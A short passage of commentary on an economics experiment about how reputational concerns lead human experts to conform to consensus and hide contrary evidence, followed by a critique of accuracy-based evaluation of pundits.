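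The experiment is good evidence that a strong consensus tempts experts to conform, and that honest reporting easily breaks down when experts don't expect to be trusted. It also casts doubt on the assumption that audiences correct for whatever experts do. But it couldn't test whether reputation makes experts contradict the consensus, because reporters knew nothing about their own ability and the rules prevented them from saying "orange" after a blue shell. It also couldn't test whether experts make detailed evidence vaguer, because reporters had only two possible messages.

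In Bocconi University's *Why pundits can be unreliable*, Ottaviani advises firms to trust experts more when the outcome is more uncertain, and Nunnari recommends judging experts by how accurate they prove to be. Nunnari's advice works only when the outcome is uncertain enough. If the prior probability of blue is 80%, blue is still more likely than orange after a reporter sees an orange shell, so rewarding accuracy would encourage reporters to hide their evidence.
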